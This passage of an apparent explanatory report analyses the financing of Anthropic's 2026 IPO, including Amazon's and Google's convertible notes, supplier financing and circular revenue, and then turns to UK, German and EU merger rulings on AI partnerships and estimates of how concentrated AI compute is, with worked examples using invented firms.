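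The cap is harder to explain. Amazon may waive it but "has elected not to waive" it, as Asianet Newsable quoted from the amendment, and yet 14.6% is plainly more than 12%. The probable answer is that the cap uses a larger total. Employees hold options on 1.77 billion shares and are due another 1.07 billion that have not yet vested. Counting these as if they already existed gives:

1.94 ÷ (13.2 + 1.77 + 1.07) = 1.94 ÷ 16.04 ≈ 12.1%

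That is very close to the cap. Amazon's conversions suggest the same thing. In October its notes could have become 1.84 billion shares, about 300 million more than after the offering, so Amazon seems to have converted notes until it reached the limit and kept the rest. This is an inference, since the published accounts of the filing don't include the formula for the cap.

The unconverted notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on when Amazon made the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the higher price, $1,000 of notes would convert into 198 shares, worth about $16,400 at the offering price of $83. All the unconverted notes together would convert into shares worth about $128 billion.

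The notes Anthropic owes Amazon also distort Anthropic's accounts. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, so do the notes, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss because the notes are a liability. Such increases explain most of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, which included a $94.3 billion non-cash charge on notes and similar instruments. At the end of September, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

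### Loans that repay themselves and money that arrives in stages

Amazon's notes carry no interest. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of them at the time of the October filing because converting them would have taken it over its cap.

If a note reaches its repayment date, Anthropic can repay it in cash, or Amazon can choose a *set-off*, deducting the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain of their commercial agreements. Amazon has little reason to want repayment while the shares are worth so much more than the conversion price. But if Anthropic were in financial trouble, a set-off would let Amazon recover some of its money without waiting for Anthropic to find the cash.

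Amazon and Google have also committed money that Anthropic will receive only if it meets certain conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches compute milestones. This is probably part of the $20 billion that Amazon announced in April, since by October Amazon had invested $5 billion more than its announced total as of April. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion through December 2030, on conditions that include targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google's purchase of shares alongside the IPO reduces that commitment by up to $10 billion. If the funding would take Google's shareholding above its 14.99% cap, Google receives interest-free notes for the excess, unless it waives the limit.

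Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as payment for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

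Tying money to compute milestones helps both sides, because the investor pays as the capacity arrives, which is when the developer needs funds to use it. Revenue targets are riskier for the developer. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's targets, but if its sales fell, Google could defer funding at the same time as Broadcom's loans became more expensive. The announcements did not disclose these terms, which affect how much of the promised money Anthropic could count on in a bad year.

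### The private placement and the cloud marketplaces

The seven chip and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the IPO paid the IPO price of $83 a share but received non-voting shares. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and the other five took $6 billion in total. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the IPO and this private placement together raised $107.3 billion for Anthropic and its co-founders. Suppliers and partners therefore provided almost a quarter of the money. Anthropic plans to spend some of it on compute.

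These purchases probably reflect confidence from companies that know the industry well, but the buyers also have another reason to want Anthropic well funded. Unlike an ordinary investor, Google gains when Anthropic pays its cloud bill as well as when the shares rise.

Anthropic also depends on the cloud providers for sales. Purchases through their marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) shows that the share had risen from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Later amendments to the prospectus give a more reassuring figure than the 48% that made headlines in October: 44% for the first nine months of 2026, which implies roughly 40% in the third quarter alone.

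The cost of these sales is less clear. Reuters calculated from the confidential draft that the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all its channel partners rose by $2.7 billion, equal to more than a third of its marketplace sales in that period. But not all those partners are cloud providers, so the increase doesn't show what the cloud providers now charge.

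Marketplace revenue is not circular in itself. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is spending its own money, and Amazon only handles the payment. But the cloud providers also buy Anthropic's models for their own use, which brings its revenue closer to being circular.

### How money goes round

Northcloud and Larch, the invented cloud provider and AI developer, can show how circular financing affects a company's accounts:

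1. Northcloud buys $10 million of new shares in Larch.
2. Larch agrees to spend $10 million on Northcloud's servers.
3. Larch uses the servers and pays Northcloud the $10 million.
4. Northcloud reports $10 million in sales. The servers cost it $6 million to run, so it also reports a profit of $4 million.
5. Investors see the sales, conclude that demand for AI is growing, and pay more for shares in both companies.

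Northcloud has got its $10 million back and spent $6 million running servers. In effect, it has traded $6 million of computing for shares in Larch. If Larch's own customers pay well for what it makes with the servers, this was a good investment. If Larch has no customers and fails, Northcloud has to write off $10 million in shares, which turns its $4 million profit into a $6 million loss, even though its sales are the same as if Larch had succeeded.

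Anthropic's suppliers have funded only part of its commitments to them. Google had invested about $33 billion by the end of the IPO, and Amazon about $18 billion:

| | Invested | Minimum commitment | Investment as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion | $110 billion | 16% |
| Google | $33 billion | $121.3 billion | 27% |

Even if Anthropic had returned every dollar of these investments to the investors as payments for compute, most of the money for those payments would still have to come from customers, other investors or lenders. The investments matter more in the short run. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year over the contract, so Amazon's investment could cover more than a year and a half of them.

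### The worry about shared failure

Circular financing can make demand look more independent than it is. At the time of the Google deal in spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future orders reported by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An investor with shares in all four might feel diversified but would still depend heavily on two loss-making developers. Rising valuations increase that dependence. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, so its profits now depend partly on how other investors value its customer.

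Anthropic and its compute suppliers could also fail together. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing and might deliver capacity late or not at all if they lost it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Financial trouble could therefore spread in either direction between Anthropic and its suppliers' lenders.

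A $63 billion deal from October 2026 has both possibilities built in. Three banks and the investment company Blackstone are financing a new company, which will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to make up any difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. Suppose $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion:

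- 72.5% of $10 billion is $7.25 billion.
- Broadcom pays $7.25 billion − $4 billion = $3.25 billion.
- The remaining loss is $10 billion − $7.25 billion = $2.75 billion.

Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this guarantee. It would have to pay after losing a major customer, and probably when the price of used AI chips was low. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to another customer, because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argued that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

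In October 2025, before Anthropic filed, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that the AI boom might end in a dot-com-style crash but was less likely to damage the whole financial system, because companies were not funding it with debt. Two months later the Bank of England warned that AI companies were borrowing more and becoming more closely tied to each other, so a fall in share prices could also cause losses on loans. The Broadcom deal involves this sort of borrowing, which weakens Gourinchas's reason for expecting less damage to the financial system.

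### Why supplier financing may be harmless

Defenders of these deals can point out that suppliers have long helped customers pay. In 1919, General Motors set up a company to lend money to car buyers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs to offer such support to compete with Nvidia, which also backs financing for some of its large customers.

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company also said that customers wanted more than its compute could supply. This is good evidence that Anthropic was not buying chips just to send its investors' money back to them, but weaker evidence that it can afford everything it has ordered, since most of its compute goes to training, research and its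 own use of Claude. In April, The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* likewise said that the Amazon deal works in the long run only if revenue from AI keeps pace with the spending.

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a warning. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent large sums to new telephone and internet companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. Many people wanted the internet, but the companies built networks faster than paying customers arrived. When the borrowers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales.

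## When a partner has influence or control

A supplier that would lose billions if its customer failed has good reason to want influence over how that customer runs its business. Competition authorities, accountants and national-security officials use different tests to decide whether the law recognises that influence, so a partnership can meet one test but not the others.

### Five legal tests

Under EU merger law, the European Commission can review a deal only if one company gains lasting control of another. The Merger Regulation of 2004 defines control as the possibility of exercising *decisive influence* through "rights, contracts or any other means". Decisive influence usually means the power to impose or block strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers.

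The UK test, *material influence*, is easier to meet. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, explains that UK law recognises three levels of control. A company with a *controlling interest* in another has outright voting control. A company with *de facto control* can determine the other's policy without that voting control. A company with material influence can significantly affect the other's policy but can't determine it. "Policy" here means a company's strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

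US law has a filing rule instead of a test of influence. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires a buyer to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase of voting securities (shares that let their owner vote for directors) or assets, generally one worth more than $133.9 million in 2026. The authorities can still challenge a deal that didn't require notification.

*Significant influence* is an accounting term for the ability to take part in a company's financial and operating decisions without controlling them. Accountants presume that an investor has it if it holds at least 20% of the votes. An investor with fewer votes can have it through a board seat, large transactions with the company, an exchange of managers or the company's dependence on the investor's technology. An investor with significant influence normally reports its share of the company's profits and losses in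 its own accounts, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI.

Access rights matter in US reviews of foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review even a tiny foreign stake in a business that deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so only if the stake gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in important decisions about the sensitive side of the business.

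Suppose Northcloud, the invented cloud provider, buys 15% of Larch in non-voting shares. Northcloud also supplies all of Larch's compute and sees technical details of unreleased models, but has no board seat.

| Test | What matters | Northcloud's position |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive influence (EU) | Lasting power to impose or block strategic decisions | Probably not met |
| Material influence (UK) | Ability to affect policy significantly | Possibly met, because Larch depends on its servers |
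| Premerger notification (US) | Buying votes or assets above a certain value | No filing, because the shares have no votes |
| Significant influence (accounting) | Ability to take part in financial and operating decisions | Possibly met, for the same reason as in the UK |
| Access rights (US) | A foreign investor's access to information, the board or decisions | Irrelevant if Northcloud is American; open to review if it is foreign and Larch's work is sensitive |

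### Eight rulings

The British, German and EU authorities have examined several AI partnerships, but by the end of 2024 and in the UK's last decision of March 2025 they had not blocked any of them. Their reasons differed a great deal:

| Authority and deal | Question | Finding | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Microsoft and OpenAI | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No | OpenAI relied less on Microsoft for compute |
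| UK, Google and Anthropic | Did Google have material influence? | No | Google had no votes or board seat, and Anthropic had other suppliers and investors |
| UK, Amazon and Anthropic | Was there a merger the UK could review? | No, with influence left undecided | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| UK, Microsoft and Inflection | Was hiring a team a merger, and did it threaten competition? | A merger, but no threat | The team brought its know-how, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
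| Germany, Microsoft and OpenAI | Did Microsoft have to notify its investment? | No | OpenAI had little German business when Microsoft gained influence |
| Germany, Microsoft and Inflection | Could Germany review the deal? | No | Inflection had too few German users |
| EU, Microsoft and OpenAI | Had Microsoft gained lasting control? | No | Microsoft's rights fell short of control |
| EU, Microsoft and Inflection | Could the Commission take the case? | It made no decision | The countries that had referred the deal withdrew |

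### Influence, but no new step

The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But the CMA normally has only four months after a completed merger becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation. It had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, or in February 2023, when Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about a new agreement. By the time of the inquiry, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

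The evidence from Altman's dismissal was mixed. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing it. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the regulator thought he might not have returned without this support. However, most of the staff had threatened to resign, and OpenAI's executives had pressured the board. Microsoft gave its views on new directors through Altman, but the regulator judged that Microsoft's role was "not decisive". The regulator blacked out the next passage. More than a year later, Nadella's testimony revealed whom he had objected to.

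Microsoft's control of compute was a stronger argument for de facto control. The CMA found that Microsoft could use it to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft had done something, withheld from the published decision, that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position.

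Thirteen months into the inquiry, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply most of OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. OpenAI had also found other investors and made a deal with Apple. In March 2025 the regulator concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, giving particular weight to the change in compute. It also warned that competition concerns might still exist. The companies had therefore changed the most important term while the regulator was studying it, though not necessarily as a tactic, since OpenAI's demand for compute was growing rapidly.

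Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already faced a similar timing problem. Gaining a "material competitive influence" over a company is enough for a merger under German law, and the authority's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* puts the start of Microsoft's influence in 2019, or 2021 at the latest. But the relevant rule also required OpenAI to have substantial operations in Germany, which it did not have until 2023. The authority found no further increase in Microsoft's influence after that, so the partnership was not subject to merger control.

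The Commission needed proof of lasting control. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said a thorough review had found none (Malay Mail, 2024), but she still requested more information about the partnership. In a speech reported by the Associated Press, she said such arrangements must not "become a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other".

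### No influence, or too small to review

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) is the only one of these rulings to find that an investor lacked material influence. Google had non-voting shares, notes that could convert into more non-voting shares, and no right to a board seat. But a side letter first signed in October 2022 gave it rights to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

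The consultation right did not change the result, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Anthropic also had several sources of compute, money and customers. The regulator read the companies' internal documents and found a lot of contact between them, most of it technical, and nothing to suggest that Anthropic deferred to Google. These documents are better evidence of independence than the contracts alone, but they describe the partnership in 2024, before Google tied further funding to Anthropic's revenue.

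Amazon's case ended earlier. UK law then required the target to have more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two companies together to supply at least 25% of a product or service. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Amazon and Anthropic met neither condition, and so left the question of influence open. CCIA (2024), a technology industry group, had argued that a 25% share was implausible because the CMA had counted more than 300 developers of foundation models, the large models that other AI products run on.

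Amazon also had consultation rights, and another right that the CMA redacted from its full decision. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* says that Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This did not let Amazon veto a sale, but a rival that wanted to buy Anthropic and knew of the right would have known that Amazon would get a chance to outbid it.

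A similar deal would be harder to dismiss on size today. The UK raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. If just 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK, that would be $163 million in six months, comfortably above the threshold. The UK also added a test for large buyers that applies even if the two companies don't compete. One must have at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other must have a connection to the UK. The regulator would then probably have to answer the question about influence that it left open in 2024.

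### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology and for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi. Microsoft argued that it had not bought a business, because employees had decided individually whether to move, no minimum number had to accept, and Inflection could still license its technology to anyone.

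The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected this argument. UK merger law covers "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", whoever owns the legal entity. The main issue was whether Microsoft had acquired a combination of people and assets that let those activities continue. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so the regulator considered the development team the core of an AI business. Microsoft had to provide some of the former employees to help Inflection during the transition.

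The CMA still had to find a 25% share of a market. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The CMA could no longer review that influence itself, but the influence helped bring this separate deal under review. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors could easily copy its features.

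Germany agreed on the principle but could not review the deal. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes a "de facto takeover" worth more than €400 million, enough to meet Germany's deal-value threshold, but Pi had too few German users for the deal to qualify for review. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential future operations in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr.

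In June 2024 Vestager promised that deals of this kind would not "slip through our merger control rules" (Fortune, 2024). Seven EU countries asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. On September 3, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests (European Commission, 2024). Martijn Snoep, who chaired the Dutch authority, complained that nobody could now assess such acquisitions and asked for a new power to do so (PYMNTS, *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*).

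### Why common deal structures escape

Non-voting shares remove the most obvious way to influence a company, but in the UK and the EU an investor can still have influence through other rights or the wider relationship. In the United States, an investor can generally buy any amount of non-voting shares without a premerger filing, because the filing rule covers only shares that carry votes. Google could invest $33 billion in Anthropic without holding any votes.

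Convertible notes carry no votes either, and US rules generally don't require a filing until the lender converts them into voting shares. Amazon's and Google's notes convert into non-voting shares, so even converting them would not normally require a filing.

Hire-and-license deals escape merger notification because a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with its owner, and new employees are not normally "assets" that a buyer acquires. US authorities can still investigate. The FTC opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal, and three senators called for an investigation of the practice after Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and key staff, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

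### Can dependence count as influence?

In the UK, a supply or distribution agreement can give a partner material influence over a developer if it makes the developer dependent enough for the partner to affect its commercial policy. Financing can also give a partner material influence, for example if a lender could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the developer changed its plans. The UK regulator set out this approach in a 2024 decision on Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and the law firm Weil explains that the regulator used the same approach for Anthropic.

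Exclusive supply makes a finding of influence more likely, but the CMA noted that a non-exclusive supplier could also have influence. EU law also recognises, in principle, that dependence on a supplier can give that supplier control. The Commission's guidance gives the example of very important long-term supply contracts or credit from a supplier, combined with structural links such as shares. The resulting influence has to be decisive.

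A large contract does not by itself give a supplier influence over a developer, because the supplier also has to deliver the capacity. The supplier has more power when the developer needs something it can refuse, such as extra servers during a shortage or permission to use a competitor's cloud. OpenAI needed both from Microsoft, which had to waive some of its rights before OpenAI could build more capacity elsewhere. Anthropic's three main cloud contracts make it less vulnerable to a refusal from any one provider, although all three also own shares in it.

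A partner may influence a company without refusing it anything. UK guidance, as cited by the CMA, also allows the regulator to consider whether a company would avoid certain strategies because it expected them to cause conflict with an investor. Suppose Larch considers a product that would compete with Northcloud's most profitable service, but drops the idea because it will need more servers from Northcloud next year. Northcloud has influenced Larch even if the two never discussed the product. Such influence is hard to prove because the most useful evidence would be a record of why Larch's managers dropped the idea, and that record may not exist.

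### Independence or avoidance

Defenders of the partnerships can say that the structures work as intended, bringing in enormous sums while leaving decisions to the developer. After the Google ruling, Anthropic said that its investors reduced neither its independence nor its freedom to work with others, according to Engadget's *The UK approves Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic*. Non-voting shares also serve a purpose unrelated to merger law, because they help founders and mission-minded trustees keep control of a company that needs a lot of outside money. OpenAI's behaviour also supports this reading, since it found new investors and suppliers even though Microsoft would have had reasons to prefer that it didn't.

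Critics see the same structures as a way for large companies to gain influence without review. In ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), a group of civil society organisations urged the Commission in January 2024 to investigate Microsoft's latest investment and prevent a Big Tech monopoly on AI development. The timing of the Microsoft case supports them, since two authorities found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but neither could review how it affected competition.

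None of the rulings found that the companies chose their structures to avoid review, so the critics' case is stronger on effects than on motives. The defenders have good evidence for Google and Anthropic in 2024. They have much less for Amazon, because the UK did not decide whether it had influence, and the CMA contradicted them on Microsoft, at least for the years when OpenAI had only one supplier. A regulator reported to have "cleared" a partnership may therefore have found no influence, found influence too late, or never considered the question.

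### State-linked investors

A foreign government can invest through a fund whose stake looks like any other passive investment. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, a project that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure for OpenAI. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

If such a fund buys 2% of a developer in non-voting shares, with no observer seat and no access to technical information, its stake will probably fall outside all five tests. CFIUS can require a filing when a government owns at least 49% of an investor that acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive US business, but non-voting shares don't count towards that 25%. CFIUS could review even the 2% stake if it came with an observer seat.

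A government can offer or withhold things that an ordinary shareholder can't. It may control the land, electricity and permits for a data centre, and it may also be a large customer. A developer that hopes for government money in its next funding round has a reason to stay on good terms with the government now. CFIUS would not normally count the hope of future investment as an access right. UK ministers could do better in some cases, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them review an acquisition that gives material influence, whatever the target's turnover. They would still have to show that the influence came from the acquisition, and an electricity contract might matter more than the shares. In the EU, a revised system for screening foreign investment will apply only from January 17, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

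### What changed in 2026

France raised its merger notification thresholds in September 2026, including the one for the companies' combined worldwide turnover, which rose from €150 million to €250 million. An estimated 20% to 30% of the deals that companies previously had to notify there will no longer require notification, according to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026). Authorities in several EU countries can still call in deals below the thresholds for review, and under the Towercast court ruling, an authority can examine whether a dominant company abused its position by making such an acquisition.

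Around December 7, 2026, the Commission is due to adopt its biggest revision of the EU's merger guidelines in more than two decades, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. Mondaq reports that the April draft recognises that shareholdings can reduce competition even when they don't give control. The draft also contains an "innovation shield", conditions under which the Commission is unlikely to block the purchase of a small innovative company. The National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) says that in deals for start-ups, the shield does not protect the largest company in a market or a "gatekeeper", a large platform with special duties under EU law. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company are gatekeepers.

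But the 2004 Merger Regulation stays in force, as Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* notes, and it still requires lasting control. The guidelines affect how the Commission judges mergers it already has the power to review. For instance, the Commission could take Microsoft's stake in OpenAI into account if Microsoft bought another AI developer outright, but it could not review a purchase of more OpenAI shares as a merger if Microsoft still fell short of control.

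## Who controls AI computing power

A supplier has less power over a developer that could easily switch suppliers. How easily a developer can switch depends on how many companies control compute. Control can mean designing chips, owning them, renting them out or using them. Nvidia designs far more AI chips than it keeps. Amazon owns chips that Anthropic uses. Meta owns many chips and rents more from other companies, but has no cloud business to rent out its own.

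### Designing, owning, renting out and using chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines company filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. It measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that a chip's value in this unit is its top speed at simple calculations divided by the H100's. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips seldom reach top speed in real work, so the unit is only a rough guide to what they can do.

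The estimates published in 2026 describe the end of 2025:

| Layer | Best estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia at least 65% of the computing power sold, Google just under 20% | The shares combine separate estimates |
| Ownership | Five US companies 71%, including about 25% for Google | Joint ventures, and a large group of unidentified owners |
| Renting out | No reliable worldwide shares | Cloud providers rarely publish how much they keep for themselves |
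| Use | OpenAI 10% to 15%, the five largest developers together under half | Secret leases, and how Google and Meta divide their chips internally |

The design figures are based on a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's publication, counts which chips researchers mention in their papers and also shows Nvidia as the default choice. But nearly all designers depend on the same factories. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors that most of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage.

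Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI newsletter put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, so the estimate can vary by several percentage points. Google owns the most because of its in-house chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

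Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines ownership loosely. It credits rented chips to the cloud provider, and sometimes credits a technology company with chips it owns jointly with a data-centre developer or outside investors. Epoch AI advises against using the figures to value anyone's assets.

The rental layer is the hardest to measure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds. Google has said that only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so its total compute overstates how much it rents out. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again, so adding up every provider's capacity would count some chips twice.

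For use, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a middle estimate for each developer and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
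| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet OpenAI may have had more available than Google's own AI lab. This ranking has probably changed since. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute to $50 billion.

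### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores more than 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose four cloud providers, including Northcloud, own 25 chips each. Larch rents 20 chips from each provider, and four smaller developers use 5 chips each.

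- Ownership: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500
- Use: 80² + 5² + 5² + 5² + 5² = 6,500

The chips are the same, but use is far more concentrated than ownership because one developer rents from everybody.

Ownership of AI computing power is currently more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%, which gives a concentration index of roughly 1,200 if all the other owners are small. The five developers' shares of the compute in operation add only about 330 to the same index for use, because recommendation systems, smaller developers and many other customers use the rest.

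The index depends more on how the market is defined than on the arithmetic. If the market is only the compute that those five developers use, the index is about 2,200, although this excludes Chinese developers and the labs inside Amazon and Microsoft. Readers worried about who can train the next frontier model will prefer this high figure, while those who think a protein-design laboratory competes with OpenAI for the same chips will prefer the low one.

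Use of computing power could also become more concentrated quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start out using 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The example is more an illustration of compound growth than a forecast, because the two developers would need suppliers and lenders to keep up.

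### How secret leases hide concentration

Now suppose that only Northcloud announces its lease with Larch. The other three providers reveal that they each have one large customer but not who it is. An outsider who assumes four different large customers would calculate:

20² + 20² + 20² + 20² + 5² + 5² + 5² + 5² = 1,700

That is just under the threshold for a highly concentrated market, but the true figure is 6,500. Satellite images might show the outsider how big each data centre is, but not that Larch was using all four.

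OpenAI had published its total power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Anthropic's 2025 figure, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had an interest in how its competitor looked, Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate.

Other evidence is mixed. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025, $6.8 billion against $16.3 billion. The gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Amazon's Indiana campus, which it reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. A campus in Mississippi had about 200,000 more, and at least one industry analyst believes that Anthropic uses those too.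 These figures exclude the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

A developer's total compute depends partly on who is credited with the chips that run its models when a cloud company sells access to them. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic pays for the chips and counts the sale as its own revenue. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips or count the sales as its own, and instead received a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting in assigning this compute, and that choice can change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

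Sometimes an AI developer's contract is disclosed only by the other party. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf, and an agreement for $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's prospectus. CoreWeave disclosed its deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in any of its securities filings. Anthropic's own prospectus later filled some of these gaps. No comparable document exists for OpenAI, which probably uses more compute than any other developer.

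### The foreclosure argument

When a supplier also competes with its customers, it may be able to hold them back by refusing to supply them, or by supplying them late or on worse terms. Economists call this *vertical foreclosure*. The argument about compute goes as follows:

1. A frontier developer cannot compete without a great deal of compute.
2. Only a few companies can supply that much.
3. Those companies also compete with the developers they supply.
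4. They could therefore ration a competitor's compute, raise its price or learn from its business.

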